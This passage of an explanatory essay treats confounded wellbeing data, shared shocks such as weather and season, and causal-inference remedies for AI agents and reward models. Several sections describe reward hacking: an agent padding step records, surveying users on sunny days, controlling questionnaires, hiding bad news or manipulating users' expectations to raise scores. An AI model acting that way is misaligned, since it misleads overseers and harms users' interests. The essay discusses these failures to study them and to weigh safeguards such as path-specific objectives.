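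The error is harmful because it leads the agent to rank the habits in the wrong order. If the slope and the true effect for phoning a friend were both 0.05, the agent would be right to pick walking, though it would still overestimate walking's effect.

An agent can use the model to forecast what its actions will do. It then aims to improve the person's actual mood, and can correct the forecast by trying things. If it suggested extra walks on days chosen at random, it would eventually find that they raise mood by about 0.1, and switch to B. If mood varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1, the agent would need about 175 days with the extra walk and 175 without it to have an 80% chance of telling an effect of 0.1 from one of 0.4.

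When an agent tries out habits by suggesting them, it mostly corrects errors that make a habit look good. In the earlier example of an indoor exercise class, which people skip on fine days, the slope was −0.2, so the class looked harmful, but the true effect was 0.1. An agent that avoids whatever looks harmful will never suggest the class, so it will never find out that the class helps.

A developer can instead use the model as a reward model and train an AI system to raise its predicted score. The agent then receives a reward of 0.4 for each extra unit of walking and 0.2 for each extra phone call, regardless of how anyone's mood changes. The agent may learn that walking does less good than phoning a friend, but it will still get more reward for walking. A more capable agent would just be better at raising the score, perhaps by finding a way to add steps to the record without anyone walking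 further.

When the model only gives advice, a person decides whether to act on it, and they may drop a habit if they notice it isn't helping. But they can make the same mistake as the model. If a week of sunshine lifts their mood, they may credit the walks they took that week.

People seem to act on such advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and 75.6% of these said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. The figure was 62% among people with the most severe problems. These rates are self-reported, so the true rates may be lower.

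### Why a longer list makes the best option look better than it is

A capable agent can consider thousands of habits instead of two. The habit with the highest fitted slope is likely to have a large true effect, a large upward error in its estimate, or both. The largest upward errors grow as the agent considers more habits.

For example, suppose the true effects of different habits and the errors from confounding are independent, and each follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. With three habits to choose from, the highest slope is 0.12 on average, and the true effect of that habit is 0.06. With a hundred, the highest slope averages 0.35 and the true effect 0.18, so the overestimate triples from 0.06 to about 0.18.

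Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises some of the figures in the original paper but still finds that the expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. The curse is often due to small samples, and more data then reduces it. But adding people to the study doesn't shrink errors from shared shocks, so it doesn't reduce the disappointment those errors cause.

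In this example the agent still chooses better from the longer list, because the true effect of the top habit also triples. This result depends on the bell curves. If a few habits follow the weather so closely that their errors are far larger than any real effect, searching a longer list will mostly turn up more of those habits, and the agent may do worse than it would with a short one.

### Wasted effort and harm

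The mildest failure is wasted effort. If sunshine fully explains the good moods of people who eat outside, an agent that moves everyone's lunch outdoors won't improve their moods, and it will use up time and goodwill that could have gone to something else.

Acting on a correlation can also do harm. An agent that talks people out of the exercise class expects their mood to rise by 0.2 for each unit they cut, but it actually falls by 0.1. An agent can also do harm by pushing a habit further than people take it themselves. Few people go for long walks in extreme heat, so a model has little data on their effects. It may simply extend the pattern from pleasant days, and an agent that relies on it could send people out in a heatwave.

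### Changing the answer and not the life

An agent rewarded for high scores can raise them without improving anything, by asking people when a shared shock has lifted their answers. In the walking example, an agent that asked about mood only on the finer half of days would raise the average answer by about 0.45, more than four times what it would gain by getting everyone to walk one unit more. People do feel better on those days, but their average mood over the year would be unchanged.

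The most effective way for an agent to raise wellbeing scores without improving wellbeing depends on the measure. The Australian results on sunshine suggest that surveying people only on the sunnier half of days would raise reported life satisfaction by about 0.01 points out of 10. Gallup's ladder scores were about 0.6 points higher when the interviewer asked no political questions first, so an agent trained on answers like these would raise scores far more by controlling the questionnaire than by choosing sunny days.

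Hiding bad news is a harder case, because it might make people feel better as well as change their answers. The field experiments on avoiding news suggest that the gain for each person would be small. But training can reward even a small gain, and the person could miss something they need to know, such as a rumour that their employer is about to cut jobs.

In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain this incentive with a causal diagram. A person observes an AI system's behaviour before giving feedback, so the behaviour can influence the person's mood and preferences, which in turn influence the feedback. A system that learns to get good feedback therefore has an incentive to influence the person. The incentive exists even in a single interaction, though it is stronger in longer ones. Ward and colleagues add that it is unclear whether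 current systems manipulate people.

### Credit for the spring

An agent that learns by trying things can still mistake a shared change in mood for an effect of its actions if it only compares people's mood before and after. Suppose that average mood follows a smooth yearly wave that is lowest in mid-January and varies by 0.1 either side of its mean. An agent starts a new programme in mid-February and measures mood again in mid-May. Average mood will have risen by 0.14 even if the programme does nothing. With 10,000 users whose answers otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the t statistic for this rise is about 10.

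The same agent would reject a good programme that it began in August. By mid-November the season would have lowered mood by 0.14, so a programme with a true effect of 0.1 would appear to lower mood by 0.04. An agent that kept every programme that seemed to work would accumulate those it happened to start in late winter.

Something similar happens with shorter shocks. People may turn to a wellbeing app during a bad week, and a bad week is usually followed by a better one, so whatever the app suggested looks helpful.

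### One error applied to millions

When a million people take advice from a million different friends, much of the error cancels out. If each friend's estimate of the benefit of walking were wrong by 0.3 in a random direction, the average error would be about 0.0003, but if everyone consulted one model that was wrong by 0.3, the average error would be 0.3. Suppose each person followed the model and put one unit of effort into walking. Together they would expect a total gain of 400,000 but get 100,000. The same effort spent phoning a friend would have gained them 200,000.

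People also share biases, so not all of their errors cancel out. The University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) describes research that found the same bias in conversations, social media posts and AI chatbots' recommendations. All three tend to suggest doing something extra and rarely suggest stopping something harmful. A chatbot that has learned such a bias can repeat it to everyone who asks for advice.

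An agent with millions of users can also create shared shocks. If an update changes its advice for everyone on the same day, there is no comparison group, and any change in mood that week could come from the update or from the news. Any model later trained on those records will learn from data in which many habits changed together on that date, along with whatever else was happening.

### Reward models that pass the test and fail in use

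The best experimental evidence for these failures comes from simulated robots. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) covers three tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on someone's arm. Software compared pairs of recorded attempts and marked the better one, using a true reward defined by the researchers. A reward model learned from 52,326 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained one robot to raise the learned reward and another to raise the true one.

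| Task | Accuracy of the reward model on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward gave higher scores to the bad behaviour than to the good, so poor training of the robots can't explain these results. In the reaching task, the robot that folded its arm and spun round scored 45.0 on average, while the one that usually reached the target scored 3.4.

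Small correlations in the recordings caused much of this. Successful reaching attempts involved slightly faster movement, so the robot learned to spin as fast as it could. In nearly all the feeding attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned that moving the spoon further back was better, so the trained robot moved it past the mouth and behind the person's head. An agent that pushes a habit far beyond its usual range could go wrong in the same way.

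Another of their tests is closer to the problem of unrecorded weather. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model for feeding had all the relevant information, but 4% of the time when the reward model had no information about the food itself. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The reward model had given extra weight to joint movements that had no bearing on the true reward, much as a model without weather data gives extra weight to walking. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the food information, so the task was still possible without it.

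Accuracy on held-out data did not reliably indicate which reward models were safe to use. Some with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Penalising the robot for straying from situations in the training data, in the form tested, made performance worse.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) later found a similar error in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, where a simulated agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a sign of success, but the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else. With the standard method, the final score on the simplest task averaged 12.9 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2. The scores varied so much mainly because some runs learned the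 right goal and others learned the wrong one, so developers who train a single reward model may not know whether it learned the right one.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward models on pairs of cubes in which the larger one was always the same colour. For a robot picking up the larger cube, accuracy fell from 98% to 54% when they swapped the colours. When the model worked from images, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, which means the model was usually choosing by colour. In a pushing task without images, however, accuracy stayed at about 99%. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the standard methods.

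Accuracy after the swap rose to 82% when the researchers trained the model on two tasks and gave it the reason for each choice, such as "the cube is larger". This remedy may work less well for wellbeing, because people often don't know why they feel as they do. The students in Schwarz and Clore's telephone survey probably couldn't have cited the rain as a reason for their low ratings, because the effect supposedly depended on their not thinking of it.

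Confounding also affects reward models for language models. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites evidence that these models often favour longer answers even when the extra length doesn't help. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) trained reward models on answers in which truthfulness and instruction-following had a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset. Accuracy was 67.8% on new answers with the same correlation and 59.7% on answers with a negative correlation. The training correlation explains only part of this gap, because accuracy also fell, from 69.3% to 64.5%, for models trained on data with no correlation.

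In another of their experiments, some users wanted helpful answers and others wanted harmless ones, and this preference determined both the questions they asked and how they judged the answers. When each group asked only its own type of question, all three reward models predicted how a group would judge answers to the other type with less than 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Treating a means as an end

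A reward model can also go wrong when the thing it rewards really does lead to wellbeing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* for an imaginary system with three states. The system spends most of its time in an ordinary state, which has a reward of 0 and is hard to leave. From there it moves to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, then to the goal, which has a large positive reward, and then back to the ordinary state.

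Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the system has a 1% chance of leaving the ordinary state each time it tries. Going for the goal whenever possible earns an average of 0.97 per turn. Now suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the costly step a value of 5 because it leads somewhere good. Under the reward model, staying on that step forever earns 5 per turn, while going on to the goal earns about 1.03. The system therefore stays, and its true average is −1 per turn, the worst possible.

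Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mistake of this kind has the same result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again. They also show how the mistake can arise when a model learns from people's choices, since people often choose things for what they lead to. Their example is an imaginary AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. In real treatment, patients resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system rewarded for each short success might never move on to longer ones, especially since a cured patient would stop coming.

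The theorem covers only this small example, but there is some evidence from video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

This failure differs from confounding because the short exercises do improve wellbeing. An agent with a perfect causal model of wellbeing could still fail to move beyond them if it were rewarded for the exercises themselves.

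### Experiments with people

None of these experiments used wellbeing data. The researchers knew the true reward and could check whether the spoon had reached the mouth, whereas nobody has a true score for a person's life. The misleading correlations were also often stronger than those between weather and life satisfaction. The experiments are therefore good evidence that optimising a learned reward can turn a small error into a large failure, but much weaker evidence of how often this would happen with wellbeing. No published experiment seems to have trained an agent on wellbeing records containing a known shared shock and then measured the effects on the agent's users.

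The closest evidence is probably a trial by Luettgau and colleagues, which compared people who got personal advice from GPT-4o with a control group who talked to it about their hobbies. Personal advice lowered wellbeing for a short time, but the groups no longer differed two to three weeks later. Both groups lived through the same weeks, so neither the season nor the news can explain the result. However, GPT-4o is an old model that wasn't trained to raise wellbeing scores, and each person had only one conversation. The trial suggests that following an AI's advice is not enough to make people better off, but it can't show whether the advice relied on false associations.

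*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a better result for an app called Flourish. After six weeks, people assigned to the app reported positive feelings 0.33 standard deviations higher than the control group did. The comparison again rules out the season as an explanation, but it tests the app as a whole, so some of the app's suggestions could still be useless.

### The proposal to train for long-term wellbeing

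Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that every provider of language models should offer at least one mode optimised for users' long-term wellbeing. People would choose whether to use it.

Anderson and colleagues start their case with how developers now train chatbots. People compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, and training makes answers like it more likely. This works well for code or summaries, but someone with a personal problem may prefer an answer that doesn't help them. In one example, a user keeps asking about a romantic interest who sends mixed signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting each time, but after several weeks it may have kept the user from facing the truth. The paper also cites evidence that flattering models make people more dependent on them and less willing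 to act for the good of others.

The proposed mode would let users choose whether the model acts as a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them. Days or weeks later, developers would ask willing users about things such as regret, progress towards their goals and life satisfaction. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate the model, and could later train on them if they proved valid.

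*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case and draws a warning from recommender systems, which choose what people see online. Companies that found clicks to be a poor measure often switched to long-term value, but in practice they usually measured it by whether users kept coming back.

The argument against relying on immediate approval is strong, but the present method has an advantage that the new one could lose. When a person compares two answers side by side, they see both on the same day and in the same mood. Anything that raises their opinion of both answers equally cancels out, so a sunny morning has little effect on which one they prefer. Such effects don't cancel out in a life satisfaction score collected three weeks later.

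Anderson and colleagues do not discuss shared shocks, which could affect each of the three training signals they suggest. The most expensive signal compares whole conversations by how things turned out. Suppose one style of conversation raises later mood by 0.1 compared with another, and developers measure that mood in different weeks for the two styles. If average mood varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.1, the worse style will appear better about 24% of the time, even with millions of users in each week.

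A signal that is easier to obtain would come from a model that predicts the outcome of a conversation from its first part. If people who talk about gardening in April tend to feel better in May, this model could learn to score conversations about gardening highly. The easiest signal to obtain would reward features of single replies that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as encouraging someone to see another person's point of view. Confounding in the developers' own records can't affect the choice of these features, but the studies behind it may also be confounded. Anderson and colleagues say that researchers would still need to check these features against outcomes that matter.

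Potential-based shaping, a method from 1999, addresses the problem of treating means as ends by rewarding a system when its predicted prospects increase and penalizing it when they decrease. In the three-state example, staying on the middle step would earn no bonus, because the prospects there don't improve. Anderson and colleagues point out that shaping helps to spread credit over a long conversation but not to specify the right goal. If the final follow-up scores are confounded, shaping will pass the error on to every turn.

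The strongest practical objections they consider are that follow-up data would be noisy and threaten privacy, and that a model trained for people's own good might become paternalistic. They reply that providers already optimise for engagement without checking its long-term effects, and that users could overrule the model or leave the mode. This is a reasonable answer on paternalism, but making the mode optional makes its effects hard to measure. People who choose it will differ from those who don't, and many may join in January or after a bad week. Comparing them with other users, or with themselves a few months earlier, would not show whether the mode works.

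Denton and colleagues come closest to naming the problem of shared shocks when they note that long-term outcomes are hard to attribute to a model's behaviour because so many personal, social and environmental influences affect users at the same time. To deal with this, developers would have to compare users over the same dates and preferably assign conversation styles at random. Someone other than the model would have to control the timing and wording of the follow-up questions.

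Even then, the model could learn to influence the answers during the conversation, for example by encouraging people to expect less from life. Ward and colleagues describe a possible safeguard called a path-specific objective, which doesn't reward a system for effects that come through changes in a person's preferences. This is hard to apply to wellbeing because changing how someone feels is both the system's purpose and its easiest way to get a better score. Developers would have to distinguish mood improvements caused by a better life from those caused by the conversation alone, and they can't do that with a follow-up score alone.

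## How can a real lever be told from a correlate?

In the walking example, the fitted slope was 0.4 and the true effect was 0.1. An analyst who has only the data can't observe the true effect, but several methods can bring an estimate closer to it. Each method removes only some errors.

### Comparing people on the same day in the same place

Day fixed effects subtract each day's average from everyone's walking and mood, which removes the effect of the weather if everyone lives in one town. This leaves u in walking and 0.1 × u plus noise in mood, so the slope is 0.1. The analyst doesn't need to have weather data or even suspect that the weather matters. The same subtraction removes the effect of a power cut or a day of bad news, as long as it affects everyone in the town alike.

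It also removes anything the whole town shares, so it can't measure the effect of the weather. Baylis and colleagues therefore used broader baselines, which removed influences such as weekends, daylight and the local economy but kept weather differences between cities on the same date. *Beyond the heat* (2025), a study of depression in India, compares people who live in similar climates but experienced different amounts of heat in the 30 days before their interview.

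Broader baselines leave some seasonal change uncontrolled. In *Controlling the Weather*, Simmons and Simonsohn (2016) found that most of ten published studies using weather to predict behaviour had a baseline for each month. But the average temperature in Philadelphia rises from 39°F on 1 March to 50°F on 31 March (about 4°C to 10°C). A monthly baseline treats all those days alike, so anything else that changes during March can look like an effect of warmth. Weekly baselines leave about a quarter as much of this error. Simmons and Simonsohn propose controlling for the usual temperature on each date, so that only unusual warmth counts.

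Places can also follow different trends, as in the Norwegian elections where rain on irrelevant days seemed to affect turnout. In *Paradoxical PM2.5-longevity estimates in global country panels*, the estimated link between air pollution and lifespan depended on how the analysis handled such trends.

### When people react differently to the same weather

Comparisons within a day can still go wrong if people who become more active in good weather are also more cheered by it. Suppose that fine weather raises walking by 0.6 + a and mood by 0.5 + c, where a and c differ from person to person and average zero. Let a have a variance of 0.16, and let a and c have a covariance of 0.08. On a day with weather S, a person's walking differs from the town's average by aS + u. Their mood differs by 0.1 times that amount, plus cS and noise. With Var(S) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.64,

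slope within days = 0.1 + 0.08/(0.16 + 0.64) = 0.2

The estimate is now twice the true effect. Giving each person their own baseline doesn't help, because on fine days sun-lovers walk more and feel better than they usually do.

An analyst with weather records can check for this problem by comparing the slope on days of ordinary and extreme weather. On a day of average weather, S is zero and the slope is 0.1. On a day two standard deviations from average, in either direction, the slope is 0.1 + 0.32/1.28 = 0.35. A slope that grows as the weather gets further from average may indicate bias but doesn't prove it, since a walk might really do more good on some days than on others.

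Subtracting the day's average also doesn't remove influences specific to one participant. Someone who wakes up cheerful may go for a walk because of it. For this kind of reverse causation, VanderWeele and colleagues recommend controlling for the outcome before the habit, in this case the person's mood before the walk. They say this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Adding every available variable is not safe either, because controlling for something that affects only the habit will often increase any existing bias, as VanderWeele and colleagues warn. Suppose half of the variance of u comes from an app that sends reminders to walk at random. An analyst who has no weather data and controls for the reminders removes random variation in walking but keeps the variation caused by weather. The slope rises from 0.4 to 0.1 + 0.3/0.68 = 0.54. It would have been much more useful to treat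 the reminders as an experiment.

### Placebo tests

A placebo test looks for an effect where there can't be one. Next week's weather can't change today's mood, so if it still predicts mood after the analyst controls for today's weather, something else links the two. Researchers also call such a variable a negative control. *Selecting the most informative positive and negative controls for self-controlled case series* distinguishes false causes, such as a policy that has not started yet, from false outcomes, such as suicide in a study of the effects of smoking.

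Simmons and Simonsohn tested the usual seasonal controls on an outcome that Philadelphia's temperature cannot affect, the length of the day in Bangkok. Cold days in Philadelphia tend to be short days in Bangkok, because both follow the calendar. Even with monthly or weekly baselines, Philadelphia's temperature still significantly predicted Bangkok's day length. The link disappeared when they controlled for the usual temperature on each date.

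In a larger study, *Short term exposure to air pollution and mortality in the US*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022) examined over three million deaths in seven states. For each death, they compared air pollution near the person's home around that date with pollution on the same weekday in other weeks of the month. They also included pollution on the day after the death, which can't have caused it. The table shows the change in deaths for each extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre of fine particles or 10 parts per billion of gas.

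| Pollutant | Around the day of death | The day after | First figure minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | +0.73% | −0.36% | +1.09% |
| Ozone | +0.20% | +0.19% | 0.00% |
| Nitrogen dioxide | +0.19% | −0.05% | +0.23% |

(The last column uses unrounded figures.) The next-day associations for fine particles and ozone were both statistically significant, so the analysis had not adjusted for some confounder. Confounding could explain the whole association for ozone, but it seems to have made the effect of fine particles look smaller than it is.

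The subtraction is correct only if the missing confounder has the same relationship with pollution on both days. Liu and colleagues also tried a correction that relaxes this assumption by using deaths from a liver disease that pollution should not affect. It gave 0.30% for ozone instead of zero. A placebo test therefore seems better at revealing confounding than at removing it.

The walking example has the same limitation. Suppose the analyst has no weather data but adds tomorrow's walking to the model, and half of any unusual weather carries over to the next day. Tomorrow's walking then gets a slope of 0.10, which correctly indicates confounding. Today's walking gets a slope of 0.38, and subtracting 0.10 leaves 0.28, still nearly three times the true effect. If unusual weather didn't carry over at all, tomorrow's walking would get a slope of zero, and the test would miss the confounding.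 A habit is also a worse placebo than the weather, because a good mood today might lead to a walk tomorrow.

Sometimes a placebo, an event that could not have caused the outcome, predicts it about as well as the supposed cause does. In *Prenatal maternal stress*, stressful events in mothers' lives had very similar associations with their children's outcomes whether or not the events preceded those outcomes. This suggests that something else about these families produced most of the association.

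A much larger association for the suspected cause than for the placebo supports a causal effect, but only if researchers measure both equally well. Random errors in measuring the placebo weaken its association and make the suspected cause's association look stronger by comparison. *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error* (Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith, 2017) examines how such errors affect the comparison.

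One common placebo test, which shuffles the data on the supposed cause, can't detect a shared shock. *The hidden toll of air pollution* reports a study of mental health in which the researchers shuffled the pollution readings across cities and months 500 times. The shuffled readings had no effect on average, and the researchers concluded that no unobserved factor had biased their result. But shuffling breaks pollution's link to any confounder as well as its link to mental health. In the walking example, shuffled walking would have an average slope of zero, so the misleading slope of 0.4 would pass the test.

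### How strong would the confounder have to be?

If an analyst can't rule out a confounder, they can calculate how strong it would need to be to explain the result. VanderWeele and colleagues propose that studies always report a figure called the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. If an outcome is RR times as common among people with the habit as among people without it, and RR is above 1, then

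E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the earlier lunch example, 70% of people who ate outside were in a good mood, against 40% of those who ate inside. The risk ratio is 0.70/0.40 = 1.75, and the E-value is 1.75 + √(1.75 × 0.75) = 2.9. A confounder could explain the whole difference if it were 2.9 times as common among the outdoor eaters and made a good mood 2.9 times as likely. If one of these ratios is smaller, the other has to be larger. Sunshine was 4 times as common among outdoor eaters and made a good mood 2.7 times as likely, which is enough to explain the whole difference.

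The calculation is most useful when other research limits one of the ratios. Suppose sunshine makes a good mood at most 1.1 times as likely, which may be generous given how little ordinary weather affects mood. Then sunshine can account for a ratio of at most 1.1, even if people eat lunch outside only when it is sunny. That leaves a ratio of at least 1.75/1.1 ≈ 1.6 for something else to explain, such as the weekend or the outdoor eaters' jobs.

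A high E-value can't show that no strong confounder exists. It also doesn't address reverse causation, because a good mood that leads people to eat lunch outdoors is not a common cause of both the lunch and the mood.

### Testing on days, seasons, places and years left out of training

Another approach is to check whether an association holds in conditions the model has never seen. With phone data, the result of this check depends heavily on how developers divide the records into training and test sets. Allgaier and Pryss (2024), in *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*, trained models on seven sets of repeated phone questionnaires, including some about tinnitus and depression. Performance was overstated when the same person's answers appeared in both sets. For some tasks, repeating a person's last answer predicted the next one at least as well as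 the model did.

Developers should take the same care with dates and leave out whole days, because people share shocks. If each prediction uses four weeks of past behaviour, as in the data of Xu and colleagues, they also need a gap of at least four weeks between training and test data. They can check whether the model depends on the season by leaving out a whole winter, and whether it depends on local conditions by leaving out a town.

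Xu and colleagues also tested models of depression across a very large shared shock, the pandemic. They trained the models on the two years before it began and tested them on the two years after, then did the reverse. The best of the 18 algorithms had an average balanced accuracy of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

A model that passes such tests has learned a stable association, but it may not be causal. Sunshine gets people walking and improves their mood in both Leeds and Lyon, and in both 2026 and 2027, so a model with the misleading slope of 0.4 could pass them all.

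The test is informative about causes when the new conditions break the link between the habit and the confounder. Suppose that in one town everyone walks in a covered shopping centre, so the weather doesn't affect how much they walk. The slope there is 0.1, and the model's failure to predict it would expose the confounding. But failure doesn't prove that a habit is useless, because walking might do more good in some places than in others.

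### Offering a suggestion by chance

Random assignment removes confounders that nobody has thought of, and an agent that makes suggestions every day can randomize repeatedly. Each time the agent could suggest a walk, software decides at random whether it does. The developers then compare how people feel after moments with and without a suggestion. The weather and the news can't affect the random choice, so on average they are the same for both sets of moments.

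Researchers call this a micro-randomised trial. According to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), a trial can include hundreds or thousands of these random choices. An earlier paper with the same main title (2020) describes HeartSteps, which randomised suggestions to be active at five points a day for 42 days, or 210 times per person. The points included the morning commute, lunchtime and after dinner.

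*Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes the best example with mood as an outcome, a trial of 1,565 American doctors in their first year of training. Every week for 26 weeks, software randomly assigned each doctor to receive phone notifications about mood, activity or sleep, or to receive none. In weeks with notifications, the doctor had a 50% chance of getting one each day. Some notifications gave advice and others summarised the doctor's own data. The doctors rated their mood every evening and wore wristbands that recorded their steps and sleep.

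On average, notifications slightly lowered mood. The effect depended on how the previous week had gone:

| Notifications | Previous week's average | Effect of a week of notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | Mood of 3 | Mood up by 0.19 |
| Any kind | Mood of 9 | Mood down by 0.12 |
| Activity | 5,625 steps a day | 165 more steps a day |
| Activity | 12,100 steps a day | 60 fewer steps a day |
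| Sleep | 5 hours a night | 8 more minutes a night |
| Sleep | 8 hours a night | 5 fewer minutes a night |

These effects are small compared with the standard deviation of weekly mood, which was 1.43. The result for steps also depended on how the researchers filled in missing data, and they found no effect on long-term mental health. They suggest sending notifications only after weeks when mood averaged below 7. Mood was above that level in more than half of the weeks, so an agent that sent everyone regular encouragement would have done slightly more harm than good.

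The trial didn't randomize the doctors' earlier moods, so it can't show why notifications worked better after a bad week. Low mood itself might make people more receptive, or a hard hospital rotation might cause both the low mood and the need for advice. Which explanation is right doesn't matter much for deciding when to send a notification.

### What a micro-randomised trial leaves open

The doctors' trial measured the effect of sending notifications, not of walking. Activity notifications increased steps slightly on average, but they lowered mood by 0.14 after a week with a mood of 9. This doesn't show that walking made the doctors feel worse, because a message about exercise could annoy someone at the end of a long shift whether or not they act on it.

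Effects of suggestions are also harder to detect than effects of habits. Suppose a suggestion leads to 0.2 more units of walking on average, and each unit raises mood by 0.1. The suggestion then raises mood by only 0.02. If mood has a standard deviation of 1 and each rating is independent, a trial needs about 39,000 ratings after a suggestion and 39,000 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. If each person has 210 decision points, the trial needs about 370 people.

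The software has to toss a separate coin for each person, because a single daily toss for all users would again compare some days with others. If average mood varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1, a 30-day trial with suggestions on half the days would have a standard error of about 0.04, twice the size of the effect, no matter how many users took part.

The agent can still favour moments when a suggestion seems likely to help, as long as it records the probability it used. If it suggests a walk with a probability of 80% on fine days and 20% on dull ones, most suggestions will come on fine days, and a simple comparison of days with and without a suggestion will overstate the benefit. Developers can correct for this by making the comparison separately for fine and dull days. They can't do this if the agent always suggests a walk on fine days and never on dull ones.

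Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply similar reasoning to reward models for chatbots. Assigning prompts at random would stop users' preferences from determining which questions they ask, but users would then judge answers to questions they might not care about.

A trial's result also depends on the conditions in which it was run. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) defines the effect of a suggestion as an average over the suggestions people received earlier in the trial. An agent that sends twice as many may get a smaller effect, because people tire of them. Season can matter too. The doctors' trial ran from the end of June to the end of December, so it has no data on late winter or spring. HeartSteps followed each person for six weeks, which is too short to show whether a walk that does someone good in June still does so in January,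 when it is dark and icy. An agent could track such changes by randomising a small share of its suggestions all year, but this would sometimes mean withholding a good suggestion or making a useless one.

Researchers could not ethically make people redundant at random, end their friendships or withhold help in a crisis to see how their mood changes. Evidence on these possible levers has to come from instruments, from surveys that an event happened to interrupt, or from the comparisons described above. Delayed effects are also hard to test. Li, Ferreira and Smith (2020), in *Temperature and self-reported mental health in the United States*, found that hot days tended to affect mental health most after about ten days. A trial that asked about mood an hour after each suggestion would miss an effect that slow.

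### Acting less on weaker evidence

An agent will often have to choose between habits before anyone has run a trial. One cautious rule is to shrink estimates from observational data. If true effects and confounding errors both vary around zero with the same spread, the best guess at a true effect is half the fitted slope. The slope of 0.4 for walking becomes 0.2, the same as the effect of phoning a friend. If the errors are typically twice as large as the true effects, the best guess is a fifth of the slope, or 0.08, and phoning a friend is clearly better.

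It is hard to know how large the errors usually are. Developers could estimate this from habits that have both an observational slope and a trial result, though researchers may run trials mainly on habits that already look promising. An agent that does little without causal evidence will also neglect some good habits because nobody has tested them, so it makes sense to combine the rule with small trials.

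To keep the agent from asking on sunny days or choosing flattering questions, another organisation could send a standard questionnaire at random times and withhold the answers from the agent until the trial is over. This would yield fewer answers, and people who feel low may be less likely to reply. The separation can never be complete, because the person who fills in the questionnaire has also been talking to the agent.

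### Removing the incentive to change the person

Path-specific objectives are a response to that last problem. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts from "delicate" states, which are parts of the world for which the right reward is hard to write down and which an agent could easily harm by influencing them on purpose. Examples include people's preferences and political beliefs.

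The method scores each action as if the delicate state had developed the way it would have under some default action, such as doing nothing. Suppose a message raises a person's later wellbeing score by 0.02 because they go for a walk, and by 0.20 because it persuades them to expect less from life. An ordinary objective rewards the agent for the full 0.22. If the developers treat expectations as delicate, the agent gets credit for only the 0.02. It then has no reason to lower anyone's expectations, though it might still do so by accident. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent brings about an outcome intentionally only if its decision can affect its reward through that outcome.

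Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns 1 point for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short one, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person would stay where they are, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

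They also simulated a service that recommends articles to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever it shows them. An ordinary system gains by making users more predictable. The path-specific versions changed users' preferences less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Moods and expectations may not be stable, since even a well-meant message can change them.

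For wellbeing, the hardest choice is which parts of a person's state to call delicate. If developers include mood, the agent gets no credit for cheering anyone up, and they have to reward something else, such as better sleep or progress towards a goal the person chose. If they include only expectations and preferences, they need to separate these from mood, which they can't do with a follow-up score alone. A trial may not help either, because experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects that unfold over more than one step, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. Developers would need to simulate the person or make further assumptions, and they would also need to observe the person's expectations somehow.

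The method also relies on a correct causal diagram, so it does not protect against confounding. If the developers leave the weather out of the diagram and estimate the effect of walking at 0.4, the agent will still recommend walking over phoning a friend.
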